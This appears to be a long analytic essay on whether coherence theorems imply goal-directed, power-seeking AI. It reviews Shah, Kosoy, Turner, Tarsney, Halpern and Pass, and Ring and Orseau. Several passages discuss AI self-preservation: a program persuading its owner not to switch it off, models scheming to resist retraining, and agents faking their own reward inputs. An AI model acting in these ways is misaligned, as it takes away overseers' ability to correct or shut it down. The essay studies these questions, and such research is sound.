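The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepts Shah's argument but thinks it refutes a claim that Yudkowsky didn't make. On her reading, coherence arguments start with an agent that we already take to be goal-directed and show that expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model for it. The early literature partly supports this reading. For instance, Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives of AI systems defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts in the world to accomplish them.

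Shah replies that readers take away the stronger claim, whatever the writers intended. Shah and Kosoy agree about the logic, since both hold that the goals have to come from something other than the theorem. Kosoy even says that knowing goal-directed agents maximize expected utility isn't very useful without further constraints, and she wants researchers to look for better assumptions.

They disagree more about whether a system could plan without having goals of its own. Shah's example is Google Maps, which finds a good route but leaves the driving to a person and doesn't try to acquire more computers. Kosoy considers the example irrelevant because Google Maps works within a map that people gave it. A generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and she argues that any sufficiently sophisticated model will imply that resources are useful. That may be true, but a system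 can have such a model without choosing its actions on that basis. Kosoy's stronger point is that if a person carries out a machine's plan without understanding it, it makes little difference that the machine didn't act itself.

### The shorter program

Ronny Fernandez makes a different reply in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He grants that we can describe anything as an expected-utility maximizer, but says that this is rarely the best way to predict it. A program that predicts the twitching robot could just print "twitch" over and over. It could instead model the whole world, work out the effects of every possible movement, and pick the movement whose effects match a target, but it would then be much longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, by contrast, asking what you would do if you were trying to win helps a great deal in predicting its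 moves.

Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as an expected-utility maximizer. In his looser version, a system seems goal-directed to you if you can predict it best by treating it that way, given your time and abilities. He expects most systems of either kind to seek computing power and try to survive.

Shah objects that this proves too much. Many people without technical training best predict their laptops by supposing that the laptops want things, yet they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the looser version, but it doesn't clearly work against the version about programs, because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on how much the owner knows. The choice of programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount.

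The shortest program that predicts an agent's behaviour may plan even when the agent doesn't. The chess program that looks up its moves in a copied table plans nothing, but it can pass the test because running the search that produced those moves may be a short way to predict them. Another commenter pointed out that to apply the test to a proposed AI, we would have to work out its behaviour and compare it with what various maximizers would do, and by then we could check directly whether the AI would deceive us.

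Fernandez also imagines that someone gives him the robot's utility function as an extremely detailed description of the world, without mentioning the twitching. He thinks that if he had to bring about that world, he would want more computing power and avoid being switched off. This seems right if the description covers only some distant end state. If it covers the whole history, buying a computer would rule out the top score, because the top-scoring history doesn't include the purchase.

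The axioms still don't imply that an agent pursues outcomes. Shah considers the test compatible with his argument, because he wanted people to base their worries on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization, and Fernandez does that.

### Simple functions and world states

Another response is to consider only simple utility functions. A policy filled in at random would need an entry for every possible series of observations. With only two possible observations at each step, a run of 300 steps allows 2³⁰⁰ series, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no one could store the table. But the policy "always twitch" fits on one line, so a limit on complexity excludes Shah's random agent and keeps his robot. Shah expects an agent that maximizes an explicitly stored utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such functions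 have to be fairly simple. That is reasonable for the functions people would write, but not every simple function makes an agent goal-directed.

We could instead require outcomes to be world states, which would prevent the agent from valuing a series of actions for its own sake. One commenter recommends a model in which the agent is separate from its environment and the state of the environment contains no record of what the agent did. Shah's construction doesn't work in that model because it has to reward particular actions. But a function that gives every state the same utility still makes all behaviour optimal, including twitching, so we must also assume the agent prefers some states to others.

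Real states usually do contain records of past actions. A twitching arm scratches the floor and wears down its joints. If each series of actions leads to a different final state, a ranking of final states can reward exactly one series, so we can again fit a preference to whatever the robot did. Shah therefore doubts that world states will rescue the argument unless we describe them coarsely, using only features that people care about. We would then need a reason to think that an AI cares about those features and ignores the scratches. Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that training would eliminate strange preferences over histories, which is a claim about how agents are produced.

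### Counting what lies behind two doors

We may not know what an agent wants, but we can ask what most possible utility functions would lead it to do. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors. The first leads to a closet and the second to three rooms. The robot can end up in any of these four places, and we assign them the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 at random. The closet gets the 4 in six of the 24 possible assignments, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so the second door is best three times in four.

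This is the simplest case of a result by Alex Turner. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved that optimal policies tend to seek power over environments that have certain symmetries. They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Turner later found that the reasoning applies more generally, whenever an agent with a utility function picks the best lottery from a finite set.

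The answer depends on what we count as an outcome. Suppose the robot has three steps left after going through a door, and at each step it presses one of three buttons. Behind the second door, each button takes it to a different room, but in the closet the same three buttons do nothing.

| What counts as an outcome | Outcomes behind the first door | Outcomes behind the second door | Chance that the second door is best |
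|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Everything the robot observes | 1 | 27 | about 96% |
| Everything it observes and does | 27 | 27 | 50% |

If outcomes are series of observations, the second door leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them, while the closet still leads to only one, because the robot sees the same walls at every step. This strengthens the tendency to choose the second door, so counting histories as outcomes doesn't by itself make that tendency disappear. A robot that cares about what it sees along the way has even more reason to keep its options open than one that cares only about where it ends up.

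The tilt towards the rooms disappears when outcomes include the robot's own actions. In the closet, the robot can still press the buttons in 27 different sequences, and each sequence is now a separate outcome with its own utility. We can pair every history in the closet with one in the rooms and swap their utilities. Each utility function that favours the closet then has a partner that favours the rooms, so exactly half favour each door, ignoring ties. The best behaviour for a randomly chosen function of this kind would look like random twitching. The same happens if outcomes are observations and the robot has a camera pointed at the buttons, because it then sees its own actions.

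The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem matches each coherent ranking of lotteries with a utility function, so the same proportions hold for coherent preferences. Turner concludes that coherence can be evidence that an agent will try to survive and keep its options open, but only when its preferences are over certain sets of outcomes. When the outcomes are histories that include the agent's actions, coherence is no evidence of what the agent will do. His argument for this last claim assumes an environment without chance. He doubts that adding chance would create an interesting tendency, though he says it depends on the details.

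People give a robot goals by asking for results, such as being in the kitchen, not by shuffling utilities over its button presses. They don't mind which buttons it presses to get there, so their goals treat many histories as equally good, which can bring the tendency back. Turner therefore still expected to see it in practice. But it then depends on the structure of the goals people choose. He has since warned against treating the reward used in training as the trained system's goal, so we can't infer directly from the counts what training will produce.

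### Random goals and larger sets of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) asks how well this reasoning holds when we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. Tarsney finds the earlier theorems too specific, because they assume a particular kind of environment or goal, such as maximizing a sum of rewards over time. In his model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree towards one of at least three final outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility rather than deriving this, because he is sceptical of the argument that exploitation would force agents to do so.

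A utility function is randomly generated, in his sense, if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is. The distribution must not rule out any region of possible utility functions. And the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero.

Tarsney then treats power as the ability to bring about a larger set of lotteries. In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more. Suppose the first door leads only to A, while the second lets the agent choose A or B. An agent that prefers B takes the second door. An agent that prefers A can get it either way, so it picks a door at random. Ignoring agents that value A and B equally, three quarters of random agents take the second door. In general, a random agent is more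 likely than not to choose the larger set.

The agent is certain to prefer the larger set of lotteries if it extends the smaller one in every direction. The larger set then contains a lottery that improves on the agent's favorite in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the larger set. More money or energy might come close to extending the set this way if it helped with every possible aim, although Tarsney admits that this is an idealization.

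The guarantee weakens when the larger set contains different outcomes. Suppose one path gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other path offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B in the first path's lottery produces the first of these two, so the second path offers a matching lottery plus an extra one. An agent that prefers A to B still takes the first path, and one that prefers B to A would take the second even without the extra lottery. A random agent is therefore equally likely to take either path.

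No measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts which one random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first position lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please might give utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the others. It gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position, by eliminating the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please might give utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others. It gets 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. To predict which position a random agent will choose, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

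The difficulty matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer can do better than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. In a world where many agents limit each other's power, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent may want, so Tarsney thinks his results might have little predictive value. He also doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will resemble randomly generated ones.

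His argument for survival depends on leaving the agent's own acts out of the outcomes. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If it survived, it could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have other options too. But if the agent cares how it acts, being destroyed and choosing to do nothing may be different outcomes. If they are, the surviving agent can't get the same lottery by doing nothing, and the argument fails.

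Tarsney mentions preferences of this kind at the end of his paper. An agent might dislike seeking power, so we could no longer be certain that it would take any particular option. He suggests that the overall tendency may survive, because if we know nothing about the agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. This is plausible for an agent that also cares about results. Suppose each robot values the room it ends up in and separately likes one of the two doors, with either door equally likely. Across many such robots, the likings balance out, and the three rooms still make the second door somewhat more popular. If the robots cared only about which buttons they press, the second door would have no such advantage.

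## An agent that cares how it decides: preferences over its own computation

A robot that cares which buttons it presses has a preference about its outward acts. An agent can also have preferences about its own thinking. It might want to follow a rule without working out where the rule leads, or to reach each decision in as few steps as possible. This possibility came up in the discussion after Anna Salamon published *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* on 30 December 2024. Besides independence and caring only about the external world, not about how one decides, Salamon listed two other assumptions that she took the theorem to rest on and suspected were not always close enough to the truth:

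- Nothing outside the agent rewards it for running its mind one way rather than another. A ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose office, for example, so rulers aren't free to choose whatever they like.
- The agent can aim reliably at things in the world. Salamon points out that it is hard to build a mind whose goals refer to actual diamonds.

The theorem permits an agent to have a new utility function at each moment, over outcomes that can include the agent's internal workings. Salamon asked whether Habryka meant this when he answered that the axioms rely only on independence.

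But Salamon was right about how people usually apply the axioms, as Habryka's own example shows. He said he would refuse to take a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another one back at any price, unless he really liked riding in taxis. Anyone applying the axioms to taxi rides has to decide whether enjoying the ride counts. People usually leave it out and treat the outcomes as cities, pizzas or sums of money.

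Byrnes told Habryka that his reasoning was circular. He agreed that an agent that cares only about the distant future should satisfy the axioms, for the reasons Dutch-book arguments give. But he said an agent with other preferences can know that it is open to a Dutch book and still want to behave that way. He added that if outcomes can be anything at all, the claim that an agent should have a utility function is true but trivial, and instrumental convergence doesn't follow from it.

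Salamon left process out because she wanted to describe the world in natural terms. She illustrated this with Scott Garrabrant's example of a married couple. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which would suit him very well, and they agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it. This seems fair to them because Bob had a good chance of getting what he wanted. Their choice between Atlanta and Boston depends on the chance they had of moving to California, so their preferences over cities violate independence.

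We could instead say that the couple care about fairness as well as cities, in which case they violate none of the axioms. Salamon thought it more natural to say that they violate independence. She compared the fairness description to "grue", a colour word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things otherwise. The comparison seems too harsh, because many couples do care about taking turns, while nobody cares whether an emerald is grue. The simplest description of the couple may be one that includes fairness.

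### Rule or search

Suppose an agent can try to solve a problem in two ways. It can apply a fixed rule, which gives a good result 20% of the time, or search through possible answers, which gives a good result 90% of the time. We treat each outcome as a pair made up of the result and the method used. A purist cares only about using the rule. A compromiser gives a good result a utility of 1 and adds a bonus, k, for using the rule.

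| Outcome | Chance with the rule | Chance with search | Purist's utility | Compromiser's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good result, by rule | 20% | 0% | 1 | 1 + k |
| Bad result, by rule | 80% | 0% | 1 | k |
| Good result, by search | 0% | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Bad result, by search | 0% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

For the purist, using the rule has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, and searching has an expected utility of 0, so the purist never searches. The purist ranks every lottery over the four outcomes by the probability that it used the rule. This is a ranking by expected utility, so it satisfies all four axioms.

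The purist doesn't need to forecast results either. If the rule worked with probability q, using it would have an expected utility of q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1, which is 1 for any q. The purist would act the same way if it learned that the rule always fails and search always succeeds, so its coherent preferences don't make it pursue outcomes. It only has to know which option is the rule, so it could be a simple device with no model of the world.

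The compromiser values the rule at 0.2 + k and search at 0.9, so it uses the rule only when k is more than 0.7. If k is 0.5, it searches, but it would switch to the rule if the success rate of search fell below 70%. Its choice therefore depends on the results it predicts. If k is above 1, it uses the rule even if the rule always fails and search always succeeds. It would still need predictions to choose between rules, because it would prefer one that works 30% of the time to one that works 20% of the time.

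If we left the method out of the outcomes, a compromiser with k = 0.8 would look incoherent. It takes a good result over a bad one when someone hands out the results, but it chooses a 20% chance of a good result over a 90% chance when it has to solve the problem itself. No utilities for "good" and "bad" alone can fit both choices.

### Lotteries that could never take place

The theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over the four outcomes, but some of these lotteries make little sense. One gives "good result, by search" for certain, but nobody can give the agent that outcome unless the agent searches. The example of the mother with one treat had the same problem, because no one can offer her a fair toss that Abbie is sure to win.

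John Broome calls the general requirement the rectangular field assumption. In a table with a row for each option and a column for each way the world might be, the agent must be able to rank every possible way of filling in a row with outcomes. This includes rows that put an answer found by search in a column where no search took place.

How serious the problem is depends on which decision the outcomes describe. If they describe how the agent will solve some later problem, an engineer could often set up the lottery, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether to lock the agent into using the rule or into searching. But an engineer can't do this if the outcomes describe how the agent makes its current choice, because an agent that searches through a list of lotteries and picks one with the outcome "by rule" has already searched.

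In simple cases, we can work out the utilities from choices that the agent could actually face. Suppose it is indifferent between a rule that works 20% of the time and a search that works 70% of the time, and also between a rule that works 40% of the time and a search that works 90% of the time. Let a bad result by search have utility 0 and a good one utility 1. An extra 20 percentage points of success are worth the same with either method, so a good result by the rule must also be worth 1 more than a bad one. Since the rule that works 20% of the time is worth 0.7, a bad result by the rule is worth 0.5 and a good one 1.5, which makes the agent a compromiser with k = 0.5.

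This method fails if k is above 1. In that case, no search is as good as the rule, so we can't infer from the agent's choices between them whether k is 2 or 200.

The theorem still needs the strange lotteries to guarantee that suitable utilities exist. We could treat the agent's ranking of them as a judgment about imagined cases. A mathematician can judge it better to find a proof by her own reasoning than by a lucky guess, even though nobody could offer her the first as a prize. Alternatively, we could use the theory of Jeffrey and Bolker, which doesn't require the agent to rank impossible combinations. It therefore suits an agent whose results can't be separated from the methods that produced them.

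### Choosing a method also takes computation

The compromiser has to find the values 0.2 + k and 0.9 before it can compare them. If it finds them by searching, it may lose the bonus for using the rule before it knows whether the bonus was worth keeping. It could choose between the rule and search with a method that needs less computation, but it would then need a way to choose that method, and so on. The purist avoids this regress because it has nothing to compare.

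Lopez-Wild addresses part of the problem by giving conditions under which a program could compute an agent's utility function. The agent's preferences must satisfy the axioms and also be computable. Roughly, this means that for any simple gamble, one program can list everything the agent strictly prefers to it, and another can list everything the agent likes strictly less.

"Computable" here puts no limit on time or memory, and Lopez-Wild leaves the search for efficient methods to later work. An agent that dislikes long computations might therefore have a computable utility function that takes far too long to evaluate by the agent's own standards.

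### Charging for computation

Computer scientists and economists have developed theories of agents that care about their own computation. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) distinguishes between limiting how much an agent can compute and lowering its utility according to what it computes. A limit only takes options away from the agent, but when its utility depends on its own computation, the agent has a preference about how it decides.

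In the model that Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, apply to a single agent, the agent chooses a Turing machine, which is an idealized computer program. An outcome includes the state of the world, the information the agent starts with, the action the program produces, and a number for the program's complexity. This number can stand for running time, memory, the size of the program or even how hard it is to find. The expected utility of a program M is

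EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where we add up over all states s and all starting information t. M(s, t) is the program's action, and C(M, s, t) is its complexity. Halpern and Pass assume that the agent maximizes this quantity and do not derive it from axioms. But an agent that does so is coherent over outcomes that include complexity.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives an example in which an agent must say whether an odd number of about 100 binary digits is prime, or pass. A correct answer is worth 2, a wrong answer is worth −1000, and passing is worth 1. Running any program that does more than produce a fixed response subtracts 2, so testing the number properly gives 2 − 2 = 0. Always answering "not prime" gives about −27 on average, because about one odd number in 35 of this size is prime. The best program always passes. A theory that ignored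 the computation would require the agent to test the number, however long it was.

For any particular number, though, some very quick program gives the right answer by just printing "prime" or "not prime". The difficulty is knowing which program to choose, and the model doesn't count the computation needed for that. Halpern and Pass think this is appropriate for agents who know from experience how the programs behave. They therefore stop the regress by assumption.

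Their 2011 paper partly covers agents without this experience, by letting the agent be unsure how long a program will run or whether its answer is right. This requires states of the world in which a prime number is not prime. Such states are mathematically impossible, but an agent that can't do the calculation has to treat them as possible.

In the number example, the agent's ranking of programs already differs from its ranking of prizes. It takes a payoff of 1 when it could compute its way to a payoff of 2, although it would choose the 2 if neither required computation. Independence fails most clearly when randomizing itself lowers the agent's utility, as in Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors. A program that always plays the same move has complexity 1, a program that plays at random has complexity 2, and the player's utility is the payoff minus the complexity.

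Suppose an agent facing these charges can choose between two prizes, each worth 3. If it takes either prize outright, it gets 3 − 1 = 2. If it picks one at random, it gets 3 − 2 = 1. Independence over prizes requires that, if two prizes are equally good, an even chance of each is as good as either. This agent violates that requirement because it prefers either prize to the even chance, at least when it has to produce the randomness itself. There is no violation if outcomes include complexity, because choosing at random then leads to different outcomes from choosing outright.

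A preference against randomizing can also leave a game without an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random. If randomizing lowers a player's utility, a player facing a random opponent does better by always playing rock, since every move earns the same payoff against random play. But the opponent can then win by always playing paper. Any fixed move can be beaten this way, so the game has no equilibrium.

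Penalties on computation can explain behaviour that looks irrational if we count only the prizes. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1, and can read signals that are each right 70% of the time. A correct guess is worth 1, and reading each signal reduces the payoff by 0.1. Reading one signal gives an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Reading three and going with the majority gives 0.784 − 0.3 = 0.484. So the agent does better to read one signal and ignore the others. Halpern and Pass use this reasoning to explain why people tend to rely too much on first impressions.

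They give a similar explanation for people's attachment to what they already have. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older professors who already had a plan enrolled in the new ones less often than new professors did. If studying the plans takes effort, someone who is fairly happy with her plan can reasonably decide not to study the others.

Most of these agents are compromisers, which predict payoffs and costs and may have the usual reasons to gather resources. In another example from Halpern and Pass, a safe contains a secret number, and its combination is 40 binary digits long. Telling an agent the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret number, so the standard way of valuing information gives the digits no value. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, so an agent with limited time would pay for them. It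 might also pay for a faster computer, so caring about its own computation can give an agent more reason to acquire resources.

The theory also allows for agents that care only about their own computation. Halpern and Pass mention a player that gets utility 1 if its program has complexity 0, and utility 0 otherwise. This player maximizes expected utility by computing nothing, so a faster computer would be no use to it.

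### Anxiety before a draw

In 2001, the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy applied a similar approach to feelings in a theory they call psychological expected utility. The outcomes in this theory are psychological states, such as the hope or dread someone feels while waiting for news and how she feels afterwards. A function assigns a psychological state to each situation, including those where the future is uncertain. The agent ranks lotteries over psychological states by expected utility.

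For example, suppose prizes A, B and C are worth 1, 0.25 and 0 to someone who gets anxious before a draw. Suppose also that her anxiety lowers the value of a draw to her by the variance of the prize values, which is their average squared distance from the mean. An even chance of A or C has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to her, the same as B for certain.

Now we mix each option half and half with C. The gamble becomes a 25% chance of A, worth 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625. The sure prize becomes a 50% chance of B, worth 0.125 − 0.0156, or about 0.11. She was indifferent before and now prefers the chance of B, which violates independence over prizes. She still satisfies independence over psychological states, because each combination of anxiety level and prize is a separate outcome with its own utility. By changing what counts as an outcome, Caplin and Leahy's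 theory can include something like the utility of gambling that von Neumann and Morgenstern had to leave out.

Caplin and Leahy also show that feelings about the future can make an agent's preferences change over time. Suppose the anxious chooser can have either a prize worth 0.3 for certain or an even chance of A or C. Before the wait, she prefers the sure prize because the gamble is worth only 0.25 to her. Just before the draw, her anxiety is over and the gamble is worth 0.5, so she would switch if she could. If she foresees this, she will pay a little at the start to make her choice binding. Her preferences over psychological states are coherent at each moment, but she still pays for something she could have had for free by keeping to her plan, as in Gustafsson's money pumps.

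*The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* also starts from the idea that uncertainty makes an agent worse off, though not necessarily in proportion to the amount of uncertainty, and concludes that we should reject independence. This is closer to Caplin and Leahy's position than it looks. On both views, someone can reasonably violate independence over prizes, and the remaining question is whether to keep the axiom by including more in the description of outcomes.

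Unlike the purist, however, the anxious chooser is outcome-directed. Her dread is a future state of her own mind, and she chooses partly by predicting how much of it she will feel.

### What the axioms can still exclude

If an outcome can include anything about how an agent decides, we can make any behaviour coherent, as Shah's construction does for whole policies. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their theory has the same feature, since for any strategy a program can carry out, we can penalise every other strategy heavily enough to make this one best.

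They reply that people keep using strategies they know are not the best, because switching takes effort. This is a good reason to believe that people count that effort against switching, but it doesn't tell us how much weight they give it in a particular case. A theorist who chooses the weight after seeing what somebody did can explain any behavior.

An agent can surely care whether its friends decide things calmly or in a panic. It would be odd to rule that the agent's own beliefs and methods can never be part of an outcome, because it could then care about how other minds work but not how its own does.

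It is better to choose a short list of outcomes in advance, because an agent can then fail to fit the theory. Suppose the list has only four outcomes, each a pair of result and method. The agent we identified above as a compromiser with k = 0.5 must consider a rule that works 30% of the time exactly as good as a search that works 80% of the time. If it considers that rule only as good as a search that works 60% of the time, no utilities for the four outcomes can fit its choices.

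A theory that penalizes computation can make predictions in the same way if it applies the same penalties in every problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Halpern and Pass give each player 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. When the players know how many rounds they will play, the standard theory predicts that they will defect in every round, but in experiments people often cooperate.

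Suppose your opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies your last move each time. If you care enough about later rounds, the only way to do better than using the same strategy is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains you 2 in that round. But this requires counting the rounds. In a long game where players give later payoffs less weight, even a small penalty for using memory outweighs the gain. This explanation of why players cooperate to the end would be empty if we could invent a new penalty for every game. With a fixed penalty for memory, it predicts that more people will defect at the end if someone else counts the rounds for them.

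The purist passes this test too, because we divided its methods into rule and search before it chose anything, and its preferences over the four pairs could have violated the axioms. The twitching robot, by contrast, counts as coherent only because somebody fitted a utility function to its behaviour afterwards.

### Whether a concern for results would take over

Most agents that care how they decide probably care about results as well. In the discussion of *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Byrnes describes a hypothesis about an agent that cares a great deal about acting virtuously, or about being docile and helpful, and only a little about the distant future. According to the hypothesis, the agent's concern for the future will override everything else it cares about as it becomes smarter and reflects more.

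Byrnes is sceptical and says he hasn't seen a great argument for it. Someone suggested to him that ideas such as virtue and manipulation become vague and incoherent when we think hard about them, while the state of the world is easier to define and harder to rationalize away. He wasn't convinced, and the argument does seem weak. Defining a good future exactly is no easier than defining honesty, and a preference for using a fixed rule can be perfectly precise.

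The axioms don't settle whether a compromiser will abandon its rule as it gets smarter. Suppose a good result is worth 1, the rule produces one 20% of the time, and the agent values using the rule at k = 0.9. Using the rule is then worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. Searching can be worth at most 1, even if it always succeeds, so the agent keeps using the rule however smart it gets. But a smarter agent may also find much more valuable results. If a good result were worth 100, a search that succeeds 90% of the time would be worth 90, and using the rule only 20.9. So a weak concern for results can outweigh the preference for the rule if there is no limit to how much results can matter, but it can fail to do so if there is a limit.

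The continuity axiom rules out giving the rule absolute priority. If the agent prefers a good result reached by the rule to a bad result reached the same way, it must accept some tiny risk of having to search in return for the better result. It could still use the rule in every case it ever meets.

Decisions about the future are a greater threat to the rule. Suppose the rule permits the compromiser with k = 0.9 to flip a switch tonight that will make it search tomorrow. If it gets the bonus only for using the rule tonight, it can flip the switch without losing the bonus and raise tomorrow's chance of a good result from 20% to 90%. So it flips the switch, and tomorrow it no longer uses the rule. But if it also gives tomorrow's use of the rule a bonus of 0.9, it would lose 0.9 by flipping the switch and gain only 0.7, so it leaves the switch alone.

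Byrnes thinks that many preferences, perhaps most, would survive reflection. A smart agent usually changes itself deliberately, and a plan to stop caring about something scores badly by its current preferences. He makes the same argument in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* about an AI that judges plans partly by how many paperclips they produce and partly by whether humans remain in control. A plan to drop its concern for human control would score badly on human control. He grants that the AI might still lose this concern by accident.

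This argument applies only to preferences that extend to the future, and those preferences can also lead to instrumental convergence. Byrnes gives an example when he explains why language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, the stored numbers that determine how they behave. He says Anthropic's training gives its models a preference for being helpful, harmless and honest now, and implicitly a preference for staying that way. The second preference gives a model a reason to resist retraining, though something else it cares about may override that reason.

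Byrnes considers it self-evident that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more effect on it than agents with other concerns. This claim is about which agents have the most influence, so it could be true even if no agent's concern for results ever overrode its other preferences.

Salamon questioned whether such agents would outcompete the others in the ordinary sense. A mind whose only goal was to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general, because supervising researchers closely would take a lot of resources. Minds whose goals differed from their creator's might then control much of the future. Byrnes guessed that practical difficulties of this kind would matter less to a powerful AI than to people, since it could modify itself more easily. Salamon replied that such an AI would still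 keep discovering things it hadn't expected, and that she didn't know whether it could stop them from unsettling its goals without giving up too much.

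## An agent that wants its own register kept high: internal states as results to secure

The purist in the previous section cares only about how it decides, so it ignores the outside world. But a preference about an agent's own internal state can also give it a reason to act on the outside world. For example, a program might want one register, a single cell of its own memory, to hold its maximum value for as many periods as possible. It places no value on anything outside its computer.

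In each period, the program can either write the maximum to the register or use its processor for something else, which leaves the register low. The parts are old and the power supply is unreliable, so the computer has only a 90% chance of lasting from one period to the next. If the program just keeps writing, the first period is certain to be good, the second has a 90% chance and the third 81%. On average, it gets

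1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 good periods.

It could instead spend the first five periods ordering spare parts and a generator, which would raise the chance of lasting each further period to 99%. None of those five periods would be good, and the computer would have a 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, chance of getting through them. After that, the expected number of good periods is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so this plan is worth about 0.59 × 100 = 59. The work would be worth doing as long as it took no more than 21 periods.

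The program therefore has reason to earn money, deal with suppliers and persuade its owner not to switch it off. A second program values the register only in the present period. Writing to the register is worth 1 to it and ordering parts is worth 0, so it writes, in this period and every later one. It would agree to be dismantled tonight in return for a slightly better chance that the register is high now.

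### Two coherent programs

Both programs satisfy the VNM axioms over the same set of outcomes. Each outcome is a complete record of the register, period by period. The first program's utility is the number of good periods in the record. The second program's utility is 1 if the present period is good and 0 otherwise. Each program ranks lotteries by expected utility, so it satisfies all four axioms. (The number of good periods has no upper limit, so we leave out lotteries where the expected number is infinite.) The second program will have a different ranking in the next period, but the theorem only concerns preferences at a single moment.

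The first program also adds up its good periods, which the axioms don't require. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from numerical rewards, accept the "reward hypothesis" that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected sum of a signal the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify which goals this holds for. A different program might value only a run of 20 high periods in a row. This preference can satisfy the axioms, even though giving each good period a fixed value can't express it. This program would also secure its hardware, because even with only one attempt, doing so raises the chance of an unbroken run from about 14% to 49%.

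The table shows how the choice depends on what the program values and what it can change. Each row has its own utility scale, so utilities can be compared only within a row.

| What the program values | Writing at once | Securing the hardware first |
|---|---|---|
| Every good period equally | 10 | 59 |
| Every good period, but each period of delay reduces its value by 5% | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Every good period, but each period of delay reduces its value by 10% | 5.3 | 3.2 |
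| Only the present period | 1 | 0 |
| Reaching the maximum once, at any time | 1 | 0.59 |
| Every good period equally, but the new parts make no difference | 10 | 5.9 |

All six programs have preferences only about an internal state, and four of them take no action in the outside world. A preference about something external wouldn't be enough to make them act. A program that prefers a lamp across the street to be lit now, and has no preference about later, has no more reason to order spare parts than the program that values only the present state of its register.

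The program has reason to secure its preferred state only if that state lies in the future and outside events can affect it. It must also give the future enough weight, as the second and third rows show, and be able to do something useful about those events. Even then, it will plan only if it predicts the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to choose. For example, a program whose predictions left out the computer's need for electricity would keep writing until the power failed.

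In the fifth row, the agent has no reason to act on the outside world. If the program can bring the register to its maximum by internal action alone, and its preferences don't depend on how long the register stays there, they are fully satisfied after one period, and acquiring spare parts could only delay that.

### Agents that can fake their inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that each have a "delusion box", a device that can replace what the environment sends with whatever the agent chooses. The agents are versions of AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each by its prior probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

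A reward-seeking agent uses the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability p and that, if so, it will get an average reward of r without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p, while ignoring it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). So the agent uses the box if p is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, being more than two-thirds sure that the box exists is enough.

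An agent whose goal is defined by its observations fakes the observations that count as success. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly makes them predictable. Ring and Orseau conclude that these agents are interested "only in some inner value".

In this first setting, nothing outside can destroy the agent or interrupt the box, so using the box carries no risk for the agent. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In the case they analyse, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of zero. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original program is intact. An agent that maximizes reward therefore has the same utility function as one that wants only to preserve its program, so the two behave identically.

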